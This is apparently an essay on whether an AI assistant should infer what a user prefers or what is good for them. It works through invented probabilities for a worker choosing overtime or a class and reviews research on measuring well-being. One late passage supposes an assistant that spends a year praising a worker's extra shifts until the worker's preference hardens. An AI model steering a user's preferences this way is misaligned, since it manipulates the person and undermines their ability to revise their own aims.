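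Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that documents like these express values as plain text without specifying what a value is or how values support one another, so a model has to interpret vague principles in situations their writers never considered. Edelman and colleagues add that correcting people's preferences requires norms from outside those preferences. They would prefer a structured account of values that distinguishes, for example, a wish for friendship from a compulsion to scroll. An assistant with such an account might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit that their alternative is still mostly theoretical.

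A vague norm can still be useful if it changes behaviour in a way that almost everyone accepts. Developers can check whether a model follows its norms by reading its answers, but they have to study users to learn whether following the norms benefits them, as in the three-week experiment on flattery. A developer could run a similar trial with two versions of a written norm, one requiring the assistant to mention the evening class and the other requiring it to book whatever shift the worker asked for.

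## Why is inference to a person's good less secure, and by how much?

Sparks and Wright end their defence of the Aristotelian machine by questioning whether anyone could build it. The machine would need facts about how options contribute to a good life as well as a record of people's choices. They also write that its inference from behaviour to objectively good ends "seems less secure than the inference from behavior to preference".

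They give no argument for this second claim and don't think the objection is decisive. They think much of the economic model's appeal comes from its formal rigour, and nobody has yet developed comparable tools for the Aristotelian model. With such tools, the learning problem might be difficult but manageable.

An inference becomes less secure when its conclusion depends on several inputs at once, because an error in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. Having more inputs does not by itself make a conclusion less secure. A doctor who has a blood test as well as a list of symptoms usually makes a better diagnosis.

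### Adding premises

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a worker prefers the overtime or the evening class. With probability 0.9, the worker chooses what they prefer; otherwise, they are equally likely to choose either. A worker who prefers the overtime therefore takes it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and one who prefers the class takes the overtime with probability 0.05. If the worker takes the overtime, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the worker prefers it.

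To conclude that the overtime is better for the worker, the observer needs three more conditions to hold, which resemble those of the evidential account. The worker must be aiming at their own good (probability 0.9), know what each evening would lead to (0.8), and value things that are good for people (0.9). If the conditions are independent, they all hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The choice must also reflect the worker's preference, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.648 = 0.583. At least one condition fails in the other 41.7 per cent of cases. If the worker is then equally likely to choose the better or the worse evening, half of those choices are right by luck, and the observer's confidence is 0.583 + 0.417/2, or 79 per cent.

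But errors often favour one option. People who overlook distant benefits, for example, tend to undervalue the class. If every failure, even a momentary lapse, leads the worker to the worse evening, the observer's confidence is only 58 per cent, little better than a guess. If lapses are instead equally likely to lead to either evening, and only failures of the three conditions always lead to the worse one, the observer's confidence is 63 per cent.

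When failures favour neither option, a short formula gives the size of the gap. Let r be the probability that a choice reflects preference, and k the probability that all three extra conditions hold. Confidence about preference is (1 + r)/2 and confidence about the good is (1 + rk)/2, so the difference is

r(1 − k)/2.

For the worker, the gap is 16 percentage points. For someone choosing between two lunches they have eaten many times, each of the three conditions might hold with probability 0.98, and the gap would be less than 3 points. For someone choosing a pension, the probability of knowing the effects might be only 0.4, and the gap would be 30 points with the other figures unchanged.

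The conditions may not be independent, since an exhausted worker might fail several at once. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, all three conditions would hold with probability 0.8, and confidence about the good would be 86 per cent. If they never overlapped, it would be 77 per cent. The direction of the errors therefore matters more here than whether they occur together.

### Why repetition helps only so much

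If the worker takes the overtime again the next evening, the observer's confidence that the worker prefers it rises to 99.7 per cent. Each choice favours that conclusion by 19 to 1, and the two together by 361 to 1, because two coin tosses are unlikely to both mislead the observer.

Confidence about the worker's good rises only to 82 per cent, however many choices we observe. A worker who wrongly believes that the class leads nowhere will believe it every evening and make the same mistake each time. Repeated choices can show the worker's settled preference, but the chance that this preference is for the better evening is only 0.648 + 0.352/2 = 0.824.

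| Conclusion | One choice | Many choices, all the same |
|---|---|---|
| The worker prefers the overtime | 95% | nearly 100% |
| The overtime is better, if failed conditions favour neither evening | 79% | 82% |
| The overtime is better, if failed conditions always favour the worse evening | 63% | 65% |

Watching other workers in the same circumstances would help if their mistakes had different sources. But suppose they all learned about the class from the same college brochure, which has a one in five chance of being misleading. A thousand workers who relied on it would agree with one another whether or not it was right, so their agreement doesn't reduce that chance.

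Evidence about the conditions themselves is more useful. If the observer questions the worker and finds that the worker knows exactly what each evening will lead to, the limit rises from 82 to about 90 per cent. Similarly, the light-bulb experiment gave buyers the running costs before asking them to choose again. Trying the class for a term may also correct a worker's false belief about it, and if the worker then chooses overtime, that choice is new evidence.

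All these probabilities are invented, and some would be easier to measure than others. A researcher could ask workers whose benefit they had in mind and test what they knew about the class. But to find out how often people value things that are good for them, the researcher would already have to know which things those are.

### Checking the answer

When an observer predicts that the worker will take a shift at £50, everyone can agree whether the prediction came true. Suppose the observer predicts instead that the class will be better for the worker. A year later the worker has a qualification, two new friends and less money in the bank. Observers who disagreed at the start about how much these things matter can accept all the facts and still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

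Hersch's *Well-Being Coherentism* describes, behind this difficulty, a circularity that philosophers of science call the problem of coordination. Researchers need a theory of well-being to tell whether they are measuring the right thing, but they need measurements to connect the theory to evidence. Philosophers usually try to settle the theory first and leave measurement for later. Social scientists usually measure something narrower, such as life satisfaction, and leave open how it relates to well-being as a whole.

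Scientists once faced the same circularity in measuring temperature. According to the historian Hasok Chang, whose account Hersch follows, they started from the ordinary feeling of hot and cold. They then adopted thermoscopes because these mostly agreed with people's senses. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. Scientists could then use thermoscopes to correct the senses when they mislead, as when someone has had one hand in cold water and the other in warm. Finally, they used thermoscopes to establish that thermometers were reliable. Hersch suggests that researchers could likewise adjust theories and measures of well-being to each other in small steps, but admits that success is not guaranteed.

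Psychologists already do part of this when they validate a questionnaire by checking that its scores rise and fall with things that ought to be related to well-being, and not with things that ought to be unrelated. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, show the limits of this method with two imaginary questionnaires for university students. One is based on the view that students do well by developing their abilities, and has questions about self-discovery. The other is based on hedonism and has questions about good and bad feelings. Suppose that self-discovery scores are unrelated to emotional health, while the hedonist scores fit well with students' income, social life and satisfaction. By the usual standards of validation, hedonism would look like the better theory.

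A perfectionist could accept all these correlations and still hold that students who develop their abilities live better, whether or not they are anxious. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that validation can answer doubts about measuring well-being only for people who already think data can overturn a theory of well-being. Many moral philosophers don't think so, including Fred Feldman, who wrote in 2010 that he had looked for psychological research that bore on the philosophical questions about happiness and had found none.

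The comparison with temperature is weakest here. A theory of temperature succeeds by explaining things like why ice melts and gases expand, but a theory of well-being also has to say what is worth having, and a pattern of questionnaire scores cannot establish that. Data can still count against a theory's factual claims. If perfectionists predicted that students who develop their abilities would be less depressed, a study could show that they were wrong. Alexandrova and Haybron, in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, think construct validation is defensible in principle, but complain that in practice researchers run statistical tests and largely ignore the relevant philosophy. *A reformed division of labor for the science of well-being* proposes combining the best parts of two approaches, one that starts from theory and one that adjusts theory and measures together.

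### Five rankings of the same people

People disagree about which standard to use, and the choice can change the results a great deal. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, ranked 14,027 German adults by five measures of well-being, using a single survey from 2010. The measures included household income, people's own ratings of their satisfaction with life, and an index that combined income, health and unemployment with the same weights for everyone.

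The other two measures took account of people's preferences. One was "equivalent income", the income a person would find just as good as their actual situation if they were in perfect health and not unemployed. Someone who has €2,000 a month and would give up €600 of it to get rid of their back pain has an equivalent income of €1,400. The other used the same preferences but adjusted for how willing people were to take risks.

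Decancq and Neumann then identified the worst-off 9.2 per cent of people on each measure. Only 0.87 per cent were among the worst off on all five, while more than 24 per cent were on at least one. If the measures had been unrelated, those figures would have been almost zero and about 38 per cent, so the measures do overlap to some extent. But the kinds of people who were worst off differed between measures. About 70 per cent of the worst off on the index were unemployed. The worst off by equivalent income were 62 years old on average, and more than half had a disability. The least satisfied people were almost as rich as the average German, and the correlation between the rankings by income and by satisfaction was only 0.25.

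Some of this disagreement is about how to measure well-being, not what it is. Hersch points out that the same measure can serve more than one theory. For example, a desire theorist can treat reported life satisfaction as an imperfect sign that people are getting what they want, while someone who thinks well-being consists in mental states can use the same reports as a more direct measure of it.

The index also correlated above 0.9 with both preference-based measures. Part of this agreement comes from how Decancq and Neumann built the measures, so it is weaker evidence that an objective list and people's own preferences lead to nearly the same ranking. All three measures use the same facts about income, health and unemployment. The survey also did not record each person's preferences, so they estimated average preferences for broad groups from how satisfied the members were. These estimates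 would not show that someone cared far less about health than others of the same sex and age.

The study also compares people with one another, whereas an assistant compares options for one person. Two measures can rank a pensioner and an unemployed neighbour in opposite orders, yet both can improve if the pensioner's back pain is cured. The low overlap is therefore better evidence that the choice of theory and measure matters for deciding whom to help than that it matters for deciding what would help a particular person.

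### Preferences are less certain than they look

The observer was 95 per cent confident about the worker's preference only because the calculation assumed that choices usually reflect preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot establish that assumption. The inferences to the worker's preference and to the worker's good both depend on it, so if it is doubtful, both inferences are doubtful.

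Mistakes about preference can also last. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of a coin toss represents workers who fell into a habit by chance in their first week and have kept to it since. The observer's confidence about preference would then still be 95 per cent after a thousand evenings. If 40 per cent of workers had such habits, confidence would be 80 per cent about preference and 69 per cent about the good. The gap would shrink from 16 points to 11, but only because confidence about preference would have fallen further than confidence about the good.

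One of Gabriel's points favours inference to the good. Choices reliably reveal preferences only about situations that people actually face, so it is hard to model what they would want in an emergency. Nobody has watched the worker decide whether to leave a burning building, but getting out would almost certainly be good for the worker, and a machine could know this without any record of similar choices.

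He also thinks that disagreement about what well-being includes is fairly narrow, while disagreement about which ends it is rational to pursue is fundamental. This supports part of what Sparks and Wright want, since a machine could recognise that Ebenezer's isolation is bad for him without first settling whether his love of money is irrational. But the machine would still need a way to judge how much isolation a fortune is worth.

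Researchers can study goods such as health and education without relying on what people choose. Lange and Grünbaum borrow the term "markers of well-being" for things that mainstream theories regard as a part, a cause or a reliable sign of well-being. A hedonist and an objective list theorist can both record whether a person is healthy, even if they disagree about why health matters. Decancq and Neumann built their health index from survey answers about problems such as disability and pain. They weighted each problem by how closely it was linked to people's ratings of their own health, so people's judgement still affected the result.

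*Positive Alignment* compares an AI system that promotes flourishing with public health, where people trust experts to guide them to better outcomes than they could achieve alone. The comparison works well for measures like vaccination, because almost everyone wants to avoid measles and experts can count the cases. It works less well for the worker, because no profession has similar expertise in how much company someone should give up for a higher income.

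Evidence about outcomes can be combined with evidence from choices. If the worker's choice on its own would make an observer 79 per cent confident that the overtime is better, it favours the overtime by odds of about 3.8 to 1. Suppose that before the worker chose, records of similar workers made it 70 per cent likely that the class was better. Those odds are 2.3 to 1 against the overtime, so after the worker takes the overtime, the observer should be about 62 per cent confident that it is better. If the records had made it 90 per cent likely that the class was better, the observer should still favour the class, with 70 per cent confidence. The records outweigh the choice only if they are more reliable than it and describe people who are like this worker in the ways that matter.

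### Easy and difficult judgements

Severe malnutrition is bad for someone on any of the main theories of well-being, because it is painful, prevents people from getting most of what they want, and destroys their health. This conclusion doesn't require precise weights, and seeing someone refuse food would hardly change it. A prisoner on hunger strike may be right to continue, but the starvation is still harmful, and the prisoner knows that. An observer might be surer of the harm than of what the prisoner wants, which could be to win a concession, to draw attention to a cause or to die.

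We can be much less sure that a particular worker would be better off studying than earning more. A small error in the scores used earlier could reverse the answer for the worker in debt.

A comparison is safer when one option is at least as good in every respect and better in some. If the college paid its students as much as the employer pays for overtime, the class would contribute just as much to the worker's security and more to knowledge and company. Any positive weights on those three goods would favour the class. Decancq and Neumann observe that such comparisons between people are probably rare, especially when a measure includes many aspects of life. The conclusion also depends on the list of goods being complete. If the worker finds the subject miserable and the list omits enjoyment, the class could still be the worse choice.

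Most everyday choices fall somewhere between the case of starvation and the case of the worker's evening. An observer can be fairly sure that an extra hour of sleep would be good for someone who sleeps four hours a night, and much less sure for someone who sleeps seven.

### Security and relevance

If a designer's aim is to make the worker better off, building a machine that infers only preferences does not avoid the extra errors. In the original calculation, a machine that books whatever it infers the worker prefers is right about the preference 95 per cent of the time, but books the better evening only 79 per cent of the time. A false belief about the class harms the worker just as much whether or not the machine tries to detect it.

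A machine that also uses records of how similar workers fared could do better than 79 per cent. It could also do worse if its designers were wrong about what is good for people and gave their view too much weight. The insecurity of the inference is a reason for less confidence, but it does not show that preferences alone are a better guide to the worker's good than preferences combined with other evidence.

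Wright and Sparks go further and say that a machine which finds efficient ways to satisfy pointless preferences isn't really intelligent. This definition of intelligence seems too narrow, since a system could be brilliant at helping Ebenezer get richer. But they are right that a system's accuracy about what Ebenezer wants is no evidence that he benefits from getting it.

A person's preferences can become even weaker evidence of what is good for them when the machine observing those preferences also influences them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system could pursue a person's stated objective while gradually making the person less able to revise it. Suppose an assistant spends a year praising the worker for every extra shift. It might then correctly infer, with near certainty, that the worker wants overtime, but that preference would be poor evidence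 that the overtime was good for the worker. The paper therefore gives weight to whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse, and remain able to change their aims. An observer can check some of these conditions, such as whether the worker can still decline a shift, without a full theory of the good.

What someone prefers is more relevant than what is good for them when the aim is to respect their decision. If the worker tells an assistant to book the overtime, the assistant has to know whether it understood the instruction, and perhaps whether the worker has misread the rate of pay. It does not have to establish that the overtime is the better way to spend the evening.
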